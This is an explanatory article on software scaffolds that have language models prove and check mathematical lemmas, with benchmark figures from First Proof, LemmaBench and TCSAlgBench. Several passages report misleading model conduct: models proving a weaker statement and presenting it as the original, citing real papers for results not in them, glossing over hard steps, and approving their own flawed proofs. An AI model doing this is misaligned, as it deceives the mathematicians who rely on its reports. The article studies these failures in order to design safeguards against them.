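# Scaffolding language models to prove research lemmas, and how much of the result is due to the scaffold

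## Lemmas, scaffolds and what a score measures

A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger result, and the proof of that result fails if the lemma is false. Mathematicians now give some lemmas to large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single request often doesn't produce the best proof a model is capable of, so people write software, called a scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), that calls the model many times, checks its output, keeps notes and decides what to return. When a model inside a scaffold proves a lemma, the credit is shared among the model, the scaffold, and the money and people behind the run.

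AI can now prove hard theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In October Anthropic's rival OpenAI had published 372 results on open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. They also report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so about nine in ten produced nothing that it published. Those were major open problems, and an ordinary lemma is far easier. For ordinary lemmas, the open questions are how reliably a model can produce a correct proof, what the proof costs, and how much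 additional software and human work it requires.

### What makes a lemma routine

A lemma counts as routine here if its proof is short, uses methods that specialists already know, and would take an expert between a few hours and a few weeks to find. This definition is imprecise, but First Proof, a project in which academic mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished work, has good examples. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten questions in February 2026. Most came from lemmas in larger works, all had proofs of roughly five pages or less, and many were too small to publish on their own. The page limit rose to eight for the second batch, in June, and to twelve for the third, in October, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

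The contributors to the second batch estimated beforehand how hard their problems were, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes those estimates. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a property of a certain family of topological spaces, then looked for a counterexample and found one at once. Larry Guth's proposition about maps between four-dimensional rectangles took about two weeks, at a third of Guth's working time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on theirs, which is far from routine.

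How long an expert needs to solve a problem depends heavily on what they already know. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński spent several days on their problem in computability theory, and a referee remarked that someone versed in certain recent papers could do it in a few hours. Richard Schwartz expected a good graduate student who had Schwartz's earlier paper to solve the geometry problem in the batch fairly quickly, and thought it might take years without the paper. This matters for language models because they are trained on far more of the literature than any one person reads. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and three of the four systems solved Schwartz's problem by carrying over the proof from that earlier paper.

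Not every research lemma is routine, and a test may favor the ones that aren't. For the second batch, the First Proof organizers asked for problems that involve a "nonstandard insight", and they dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a result in the literature. People prove many routine lemmas that way, so a score on such a set probably understates how well the same system would do on the everyday lemmas of a working paper. First Proof did not try to measure by how much. However, both kinds of lemma come after much of the creative work, when somebody has already chosen the definitions and found the right thing to prove. In the February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues say explicitly that they test only this last, best-specified stage of research.

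### From a statement to a returned proof

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang contributed a problem about matroids to the second batch. A matroid is a finite set with a rule for which of its subsets count as independent, generalizing linear independence. Certain closed subsets, called flats, form an ordered structure, and for some matroids that structure has a symmetry that reverses the order. Payne and Wang asked whether the symmetry extends to a larger ordered collection of geometric objects that contains a copy of the flats, and it does. They called the result an interesting technical proposition, within reach of an advanced graduate student in the area, and split the work into three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing the map that extends the symmetry, and verifying that the map is well defined.

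The simplest way to get a proof is to give the question to a base model, meaning a language model without a scaffold, and ask for a complete and rigorous argument. First Proof did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the call cost $14 on this problem. That call was one attempt, meaning a complete try at a problem, whether or not it produces a candidate proof.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that combines many model calls, most of them to GPT-5.5 Pro, into one attempt at a proof. One call, the "author", writes a draft in one file and records ideas and dead ends in another. A separate call, the "critic", receives the files and lists gaps and errors, and the author revises the draft. The author can also send questions to models from other companies or to a program that runs computer algebra. The critic is a verifier, the general term for anything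 that judges a candidate proof, whether a language model, a proof checker or a person. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for instance, a verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a list of errors, each tied to a passage.

A filter is the rule that uses the verifiers' judgments to decide which candidate, if any, to return. ProofCouncil accepts a proof only if the author has marked it ready, the critic has accepted it, and a fresh critic with no memory of earlier rounds accepts it too. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. The budget is the amount of time, money or tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that a system may use on a problem. On Payne and Wang's problem, ProofCouncil spent $321, more than twenty times the price of the single call. A critic accepted the proof, but the human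 referees then rejected it because it relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove.

A test scores a whole system, made up of the base model, the scaffold and the budget. Coverage, which papers often write as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Precision is the share of returned proofs that are correct. In First Proof's third batch, Siege, a scaffold from Anthropic, submitted nothing on five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It therefore solved 30% of the set with a precision of 60%. A mathematician who has to read every returned proof may care more about precision, and First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in that batch to encourage systems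 to return nothing rather than a wrong proof.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Those proofs were all informal, meaning they were written in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who can fill in the omitted steps. Errors tend to occur in those steps. The referees of the second batch kept finding AI solutions that were meticulously detailed in the easy parts but cursory in the hardest, sometimes with a remark that a key claim follows from standard arguments.

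A formal proof leaves no gaps. A person or machine writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The kernel is therefore a very good verifier for a scaffold. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic loop that alternated between a language model and Lean reproduced those successes, but cost more on the hardest problems.

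Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, if a lemma concerns all graphs with some property, the translator might define that property so strictly that no graph has it. The formal statement is then trivially true and Lean accepts a two-line proof, but the original lemma remains unproved. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* single out this translation as the step where a machine check can certify the wrong theorem. Rute (2025), on the Lean forum, mentions three cruder faults to look for in a stranger's file: it does not compile, it changes the theorem's statement, or it assumes extra axioms.

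Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 17 million lines of Lean, is far too long for anyone to read, so it is a good case for seeing how much of the checking can be left to software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four criteria: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Programs did nearly all the work on the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an extra axiom. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Using them was a sensible precaution against bugs in the kernel, since Breitner (2026),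 in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of such bugs in 2026. The first criterion needed human judgment, but experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

A new lemma usually has no vetted formal statement. Someone has to write one, along with any definitions the library lacks, and someone else should check it. This work can lag well behind the proving. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but Leech and colleagues wrote that four days after the release, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

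Informal proofs carry the same risk. Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on open problems from working researchers, who reviewed 21 of the outputs. Two were correct proofs of an easier version of the problem. The critic interprets the statement the same way as the author, so further rounds of criticism were unlikely to catch the mistake.

### What a score measures

A test of such systems usually ends in one number, and people usually attach that number to the model. It depends on more than the model:

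score = S(model, scaffold, budget, problem set)

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the joint product of a model M and a harness H. The longer form also includes the budget and the problem set, which here includes the grading rule. Schmitt and colleagues, for example, raised ProofCouncil's limit from 10 rounds to 200 during development, and there is no reason to expect the same score at both settings.

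"The model scores 70%" specifies the first variable but not the other three. First Proof has twice produced a result of seven out of ten, but the two results measure different things. In June, seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not a 70% score for any one of them. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten on new problems without a scaffold, for $36 in total. The grading had also changed to a scale from −1 to 1, with a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. The same survey advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

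The scaffold effect is the change in score when the scaffold changes and the base model stays the same. Ideally the budget and the problem set stay the same too, so that the effect is a simple difference:

S(model, scaffold B, budget, problem set) − S(model, scaffold A, budget, problem set)

The scaffold's contribution is hard to measure cleanly because elaborate scaffolds tend to spend more. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but ProofCouncil cost $1,888, over fifty times as much, and used models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. The scaffold, the extra spending and the other models could each have contributed to the two-problem lead. The comparison also doesn't show what fifty plain calls to GPT-6 Astra per problem would have found for about the same price.

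The values to put into the formula depend on what one wants to know. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, scaffold and budget to bring out what a model can do. Finding a model's limits requires a lot of elicitation effort, since a low score may only reflect a poor scaffold. A mathematician with $20 to spend on one lemma wants to know the score at that budget.

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) similarly treats claims about AI's mathematical ability as a template with blanks, including ones for the expense, the success rate and the level of human supervision. Tao adds that much of the public evidence leaves out the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human scaffolding. The formula above has no term for human supervision and assumes that nobody intervenes during a run. First Proof enforces that assumption by running the systems itself. If a mathematician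 steers the model partway through, the result is partly the mathematician's, and the formula no longer applies.

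## The loop of proposing, checking and revising a proof

ProofCouncil's author and critic take turns until the critic accepts a draft or the scaffold reaches one of its limits. Other groups have built much the same loop. One of the simplest is Rethlas, the informal half of the system in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). One agent writes a proof and another checks it. If the proof passes, the run ends and a separate agent tries to translate it into Lean. If it fails, the first agent revises it using the checker's feedback. Other designs add a limit on rounds, a way to discard a hopeless draft, or a record of what has failed.

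### The steps of the loop

With a limit on rounds and a choice between repairing and restarting, the loop takes about ten lines:

```
verdict = "wrong"              # so that round 1 starts with a fresh draft
repeat at most N times:
    if verdict == "wrong":
        proof = prover(statement, notes)
    else:                      # the verdict was "fixable"
        proof = reviser(statement, proof, faults)
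    verdict, faults = verifier(statement, proof)
    if verdict == "correct":
        return proof
return "no proof found"
```

Each of the three functions is a request to a language model. The model receives only what the scaffold puts into the request, so much of the design work is deciding what to include. The prover receives the statement, along with any notes, and returns a complete candidate proof. The verifier receives the statement and the candidate, and returns a verdict and a list of faults, ideally with the exact step where each occurs. It usually doesn't receive the reasoning that led to the candidate, which can make a bad proof look convincing. The reviser receives the statement, the candidate and the faults, and returns a new candidate.

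### An invented example

The following run is invented to illustrate the loop. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. It is connected if one can get from any vertex to any other along edges. The lemma is that a graph with n vertices and more than (n−1)(n−2)/2 edges is connected.

The prover's first draft argues by contradiction. Suppose the graph is not connected. Then its vertices split into a group of k and a group of n−k with no edge between them, so it has at most

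f(k) = k(k−1)/2 + (n−k)(n−k−1)/2

edges. The draft goes on: "This is largest when the two groups have equal size, so the graph has at most n(n−2)/4 edges." That number is no greater than (n−1)(n−2)/2, which contradicts the assumption, and the draft ends there.

The verifier tests the claim about equal groups on a small case, n = 6. Two groups of three allow 3 + 3 = 6 edges, while groups of one and five allow 0 + 10 = 10, so the claim is false. The verifier gives these numbers as evidence and returns the verdict "fixable" because the split into two groups and the formula for f(k) are right. The mistake is easy to make because an even split does maximize the number of pairs *between* the groups, but a disconnected graph has no edges between them.

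The reviser keeps the setup and replaces the bad step. Expanding the formula gives f(k) = k² − nk + n(n−1)/2. This is a convex function of k, so for k from 1 to n−1 it is largest at the two ends, where it equals (n−1)(n−2)/2. A disconnected graph therefore never has more than (n−1)(n−2)/2 edges, which is enough to prove the lemma. The verifier accepts this version in round 2 and the loop returns it.

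The lemma and the final inequality in the first draft were both true, so a verifier that only tested the lemma on small graphs would have found nothing wrong. The loop depends on a verifier that checks the individual steps.

### How real systems differ

The systems differ most in who decides whether to repair or restart, and in how much survives from one round to the next.

*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a protocol from autumn 2025 that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in every role and carries little information from one round to the next. When the verifier rejects a proof, it gives the position of each flaw and the evidence for it, but its instructions forbid it to suggest fixes. A new prover then receives the statement, the rejected proof and the feedback, and decides whether it can repair the proof with minimal changes or must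 write a new one. Le Duc and Liberti discard every instance of the model after one use, partly because they suspect that a model that has seen its own failed reasoning is less likely to try new ideas. A second verifier with a slightly different prompt checks each proof after the first, and the loop stops after 15 rounds.

The protocol produced proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in three to nine rounds each. It also produced proofs or refutations for 20 of 66 conjectures about cyclic numbers, a relative of the primes. The verifier accepted six of those 20 in the first round, while one took all 15 rounds. However, these figures mostly measure what the verifier would accept. Le Duc and Liberti warn against taking any of the proofs as correct yet, and outside experts had already rejected some that the two researchers had believed.

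Aletheia, from Google DeepMind, runs on Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its generator, verifier and reviser, each of which makes several calls to the base model. According to the flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the verifier outputs a solution it judges correct, sends one that needs minor fixes to the reviser, and returns the problem to the generator if it finds a critical flaw. The run ends without a solution if it reaches a preset number of tries.

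Aletheia fairly often returns no solution, which Feng and colleagues count as a strength. It returned solutions for fewer than 60% of the problems in FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises, with a precision above 82%. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions with a precision of 96%.

Aletheia can also search the web, which changed the kind of mistakes it made more than it eliminated them. Without search, the model invented papers. After being trained to use search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results that aren't in them. For example, it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Access to Python made little difference to its calculation errors.

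Bolzano (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), an open-source scaffold from Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences, passes a written record from each round to the next instead of a single draft. In each round, several provers can work at the same time from the same documents, without seeing one another's answers. A single verifier reads all the answers, looks for unjustified steps, combines ideas that fit together, and proposes changes to three shared files. One file holds insights, conjectures and failed approaches, another holds detailed candidate proofs, and the third describes the current outcome for the researcher. The provers cannot edit these files. A summarizer then writes a short account of the round for use in later rounds. A run has no early exit, so "completed" means only that it has used its preset number of rounds.

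The evidence for Bolzano consists of results without a baseline. In the first *Bolzano* report, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) present eight results that domain experts checked. They class six as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous. In the later paper, Zámečník and colleagues describe about 3,800 unattended runs on open problems that language models had extracted from papers, with two or four rounds per problem. They estimate that a little over 200 succeeded, based partly on other models' assessments. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed four, though for two of those they reviewed only the main idea. All of these runs used a single prover, so they provide no evidence on whether parallel provers help. The paper also includes no comparison with the plain model, so it is unclear how many of the 200 problems that model would have solved if asked directly.

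Ansatz has the most elaborate memory of the four. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a group of workers that share two graphs. The fact graph contains statements that the verifier has accepted, each linked to the statements its proof uses. If the system later withdraws a fact, it also removes everything declared to depend on that fact. The exploration graph contains plans, obstacles, counterexamples and dead ends. A curator agent scores how promising each open direction is, and workers consult the scores when choosing what to do next.

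Ansatz can also reuse material from earlier problems. Workers can search past projects for accepted facts, failures, and lessons that the curator recorded at the end. One such lesson might be that a plan to prove something locally deserves a high score only once somebody has shown how to combine the local results. The 20 most recent lessons go into the next curator's instructions. Workers treat a mathematical claim from another project only as a lead and must prove it again before using it. This rule is sensible because an error in one project could otherwise spread to all the later ones.

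Ansatz's developers tested parts of its design by removing or replacing them and running the system on the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. The full system passed all ten by the study's own criterion, which counted one partial result as a pass. The system passed eight with a flat notebook in place of the fact graph, seven without the exploration graph and curator, six when workers reviewed their own proofs, and six when the main agent could not ask for strategic advice. Language models judged these outcomes. The full system's total includes searches that the developers continued after a first run, so some of the gap may come from extra searching. None of the four tests removed only the memory across problems. Workers searched other projects 315 times, but the paper doesn't trace whether anything they found ended up in a proof.

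A large store of accepted facts also doesn't guarantee progress. One problem accounted for 4,102 of the 5,013 facts that Ansatz accepted on the batch, and Ansatz never fully solved it.

### Where the loop breaks

A verifier can make the same mistake as the prover. In the graph example, a verifier that also took even splits to allow the most edges would have passed the first draft. While building their own open-source scaffold, An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) found that a model tended to approve its own reasoning when it checked a proof in the same session in which it had written it. Moving the check to a separate call helped, but the same model still missed subtle flaws in the kind of argument it produces. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to agent loops in software, describes a similar effect, in which the score can rise while the quality stalls or falls if one model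 both produces and judges the work.

Ansatz reports that in the version where workers reviewed their own proofs, they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of 206 records that had passed self-review. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 206 were not a random sample and the fresh verifier was itself a language model that could be wrong. Even so, a rejection rate under half a percent looks too low for research mathematics.

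The verifier may not have to be a different model from the prover. An and colleagues ran QED with GPT-5.5 in both roles on 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and human experts agreed with all 17. The prover and verifier had separate contexts, and the verifier worked in stages, checking the statement, the citations and the overall structure before individual steps. An and colleagues had found that a verifier given all of these jobs at once missed critical problems. With only 17 accepted proofs, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, and they don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. Still, the result suggests that a separate context and a strict checklist, divided into stages, can provide much of the benefit of a second model.

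If a wrong lemma gets past the verifier, memory makes the damage worse. Zámečník and colleagues note that an incorrect lemma can persist in Bolzano's files and that later agents may repeat it with growing confidence. Ansatz addresses this by removing the facts that depend on a wrong one, but only after the error is caught, and only for dependencies that the workers declared.

Some repairs hide a gap instead of closing it. When the verifier objects that a step lacks justification, the reviser may only restate the step more confidently. In the graph example, it could have written "by a standard argument, the extreme case is one isolated vertex," which is true but would leave the main step unproved. An and colleagues saw the same habit of skimping on the hardest step that First Proof's referees had complained about. QED therefore requires the prover to tag each hard, original step, and the verifier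 rejects words such as "clearly" inside the tags. When An and colleagues dropped this requirement on two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound.

Google DeepMind had a similar failure in February on the first batch of First Proof problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a final review rated the outputs of two versions of Aletheia as correct, fixable or wrong. It rated one version's proof of problem 7 as fixable, wrongly treating the core of the argument as sound. The model revised the proof, and human experts then found the revised proof critically flawed. It relied on the claim that if a space has a symmetry of order two that moves every point, its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape, must be even. The justification for this claim works only under finiteness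 assumptions that the proof didn't establish.

During the loop, a model can also end up proving an easier statement than the one it was given. An and colleagues saw models change a quantifier, add an assumption or prove a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. One of Le Duc and Liberti's refutations was formally correct, but they said it would satisfy no mathematician, because it used one of finitely many exceptions and did not address the general pattern. Two of their proofs held only for sufficiently large numbers. In Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems, most of the technically correct solutions answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended.

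QED guards against changes to the statement by comparing what the proof establishes with the original, word by word, and failing the proof on any difference. This should catch a missing case or an added hypothesis, but it can't catch a word that the prover and the verifier both misread. On problem 5 of the February test, one version of Aletheia interpreted "slice filtration" in an archaic sense, though the wording of the question left some room for this.

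Fresh contexts keep the prover's reasoning from influencing the verifier, but they also lose information. In Le Duc and Liberti's protocol, a new prover receives only the latest draft and feedback, so an approach that failed in round 2 can come back in round 6. QED's simple mode passes along the same two things and had this problem. On the two probability problems, its prover kept changing strategy without developing any one far enough, and it solved neither.

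QED's other mode adds a call that diagnoses each failure. If the plan is sound but the execution is bad, the prover rewrites the proof under the same plan. If the plan has a gap, another agent amends it. The system starts over only if the whole approach looks hopeless, and each level has its own limit. This mode solved both problems, with proofs of 20 and 15 pages, whereas the simple mode had never produced more than 10. However, it also splits the proof into planned steps before the prover writes it, and An and colleagues didn't test the planning and the diagnosis separately.

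Software faults can be mistaken for mathematical failures. Le Duc and Liberti's program abandons a problem after too many "bad gateway" errors from OpenAI's servers, and harder problems run into more of these errors because they take longer. Le Duc and Liberti also had to rerun five of the conjectures after a mishap with their files. QED can resume after a crash by scanning its output folder for the last finished stage. For four of the ten problems in February, Feng and colleagues counted "no solution found" and running out of time as the same result. This is reasonable for a user, but it makes it harder to tell what the model was unable to prove.

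### Whether a reasoning model already runs the loop

Current models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Heimdall* (2025), a paper on training models as verifiers, describes how such models keep reflecting on their own claims and searching for workable solutions. If a model already drafts, checks and repairs a proof in its chain of thought, an external loop might only add more thinking, and letting the model think for longer could give the same result.

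The cleanest test of this comes from Aletheia, whose developers compared it with Deep Think on the same base model. On the olympiad-style problems, Deep Think's score rose to about 90% with more computing power, and Aletheia scored 93%. On the PhD-level exercises, Deep Think reached roughly 38% and Aletheia roughly 46%. In both cases Aletheia did better than Deep Think runs that used more computing power, so more thinking did not fully replace the loop, at least in the range they tested. The gains were modest, though, and some of the gain on the exercises may come from web search. Deep Think ran without tools, and Feng and colleagues state that Aletheia also did so on the olympiad problems, but they don't say whether it did on the exercises.

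They offer two possible explanations for why a separate check helps, but didn't test either. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it can't find a proof. Or a long chain of thought may make its conclusion seem better supported than it is, so that the model notices the flaw only when it sees the finished proof without the reasoning behind it. Both are plausible, and either would explain why it matters that the verifier starts from a clean context.

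Comparisons on research problems are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, and it solved eight without the external loop, using about twice the computing power. This overstates Aletheia's advantage, because Deep Think had no chance to solve problems that Aletheia had missed. An and colleagues made five single calls to GPT-5.5 Pro on each of their two probability problems, and every answer omitted essential steps. This comparison also favors the scaffolded system, QED, which had already solved both problems and had spent about $1,000 on one and $200 on the other, probably far more than the ten calls cost.

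The olympiad results from 2025 suggest that an external loop and a better reasoner can partly substitute for each other. Le Duc and Liberti reported that their loop around GPT-5 solved as many problems as the unreleased models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had prepared for the contest. Feng and colleagues cite a hand-built loop by Huang and Yang that brought several public models to the gold-medal level. Models have since become able to do much of the loop's work themselves. The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computing power of the July 2025 version to reach the same olympiad score, and GPT-6 Astra achieved its score on First Proof's October problems without an external loop.

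The objection is probably right about a growing share of routine lemmas, which a plain call to a strong model will prove without the added cost of the loop. It is weaker where the loop supplies something that a longer chain of thought can't, such as a check by another company's model or by the Lean kernel, or notes on work that no longer fits in the model's context window.

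## Repeated attempts and what they can gain

A scaffold can discard a failed proof instead of repairing it, and prompt the model again from scratch. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second call with the same prompt usually produces a different proof, and a model may succeed on the fifth or fiftieth call after failing on the first. Repeated attempts need no critic, notes or memory, so they are a natural baseline for more elaborate scaffolds.

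### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Suppose one attempt proves a given lemma with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator makes n attempts and counts c correct ones. The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p, but it comes out too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this bias:

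1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. For example, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures. The estimate for k = 5 is therefore 78%, whereas putting 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%.

The estimator only works for k up to n, and it returns zero for any lemma without a success. That zero can be too pessimistic, since 24 attempts at a lemma with p = 0.1 will all fail about 8% of the time.

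Papers also differ in what they count as an attempt. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of Lean problems in applied mathematics, uses "Pass@32" in its repair loop to mean success within 32 turns of a single run. In *OProver* (2026), which describes a model trained to write and revise Lean proofs, each of the 32 samples is a run of several rounds. Neither result is comparable with one from 32 single drafts.

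### Why the average success rate misleads

The formula applies to one lemma. It's tempting to apply it to a whole collection by using the average p, but this overestimates coverage whenever the lemmas differ in difficulty. Suppose half the lemmas have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.002, for a mean of 0.101:

| Attempts (k) | Easy half | Hard half | True coverage | Prediction from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
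| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 1% | 34% | 41% |
| 20 | 99% | 4% | 51% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 18% | 59% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 93% | 100% |

By the twentieth attempt the model has proved nearly all the easy lemmas, and further attempts go almost entirely to lemmas that it proves once in 500 tries. Going from 20 attempts to 100 costs five times as much and raises the share of lemmas proved by eight percentage points.

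Real collections of lemmas vary continuously in difficulty, which smooths out the steps. Roughly, k attempts are enough for lemmas with p above 1/k, so ten times as many attempts are enough for lemmas with p ten times lower. If each tenfold range of p contains about the same number of lemmas, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of points.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) showed this pattern in experiments and made repeated sampling a standard idea. Coverage rose over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, often roughly in proportion to its logarithm. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

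Later work explained where the curve comes from. The failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially with k, yet the average over a benchmark often falls only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1) for some positive b. The core of the calculation is short. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and averaging that over the density gives, up to a constant,

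∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = Γ(b) k^(−b)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ(b) is a fixed number for a given b. With b = 0.3, halving the share of unproved lemmas takes about ten times as many attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had fitted observed curves in a similar way, using a Beta distribution for the difficulty. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also covers the opposite case, in which almost no problems have p near zero and failures disappear faster than any power of k.

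The slow growth therefore depends as much on the problem set as on the model, and a curve measured on one collection may not hold for another. For some collections, p is so small that repetition is nearly useless. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports that a small Lean-writing model proved 13 of 4,028 lemmas with 16 independent attempts at each.

The yield from repeated attempts can drop quickly. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 randomly chosen open conjectures from recent papers to OpenAI models in three passes. The models proposed a proof or counterexample for 82 of the 200 (41%) in the first pass, 26 of the remaining 118 (22%) in the second, and 17 of the remaining 92 (18%) in the third. The rate fell even though each pass used a stronger model than the one before and showed it the previous attempt. This was probably because the easier conjectures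 were already gone, but the later passes also had no web search. No experts checked the proposed resolutions.

When a budget covers many lemmas, it makes sense to stop working on each one as soon as a verifier accepts a proof. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) builds a method on this idea and finds that the method still helps with an unreliable verifier, as long as the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one.

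### Attempts that share a mistake

All of this assumes that attempts at the same lemma are independent. Separate calls with the same prompt are independent, but in many scaffolds the attempts share material, such as a plan or a file of notes.

Suppose a model finds a workable plan 10% of the time and can turn a workable plan into a correct proof half the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, as in the first example, and 20 attempts that each start with a new plan have 64% coverage. If all 20 attempts instead use the same plan, coverage is just under 10%, because nine times out of ten the plan is unworkable and every attempt fails. The single-attempt success rate is the same in both designs, so measuring it would not reveal the difference in coverage.

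Even fully independent calls tend to return similar attempts. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fix, Not Just Resample* that one model's guesses cluster around what it already tends to produce, so a proof that needs an unusual idea may never turn up within a realistic budget. Using another model or a different prompt may help by changing p, the chance that a single attempt proves the lemma, which more draws from the same model and prompt can't do.

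### Rates on results from recent papers

The best data on routine lemmas come from *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026), which takes lemmas from new preprints. A language model collects the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs from earlier in the preprint, and another call discards lemmas that are still not self-contained. The model under test gets one attempt at a proof in numbered steps, and a language model judges the proof.

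| Papers from | Lemmas tested | Best model | Proved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

Peyronnet and colleagues interpret this rise as rapid progress by the models, and some of it surely is. But GPT-5 was the best model on both of the first two batches, and its rate more than doubled between them. That part of the rise must be due to differences between the batches, changes to the filtering, or updates to GPT-5 under the same name.

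Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own April proofs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of them. The table uses the strictest judge. Mathematicians read 44 of the proofs from the first batch and agreed with 67% to 83% of the judges' acceptances, depending on the model. Nobody has checked the judges' acceptances this way for the later batches.

LemmaBench doesn't report success rates for repeated attempts, but *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, on harder problems. Its 398 problems are main theorems from 138 papers at two 2026 conferences in theoretical computer science. The model works offline with a library of the prior work that each paper cites, but it can't see the lemmas used in the original proofs. GPT-5.5 checks each proof three times, and the proof is accepted if it passes at least two checks.

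Yang and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the direct setting, the model wrote a proof in a single call, and they repeated this ten times. In the discussion setting, a prover revised its proof for up to ten rounds in response to a verifier, and they repeated the whole run five times. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | One direct call | Any of ten direct calls | One discussion run | Any of five discussion runs |
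|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol max | 5.8% | 13.8% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | 3.3% | 7.0% | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Fable 5 xhigh | 6.8% | 11.3% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Fable 5 high | 4.5% | 14.6% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
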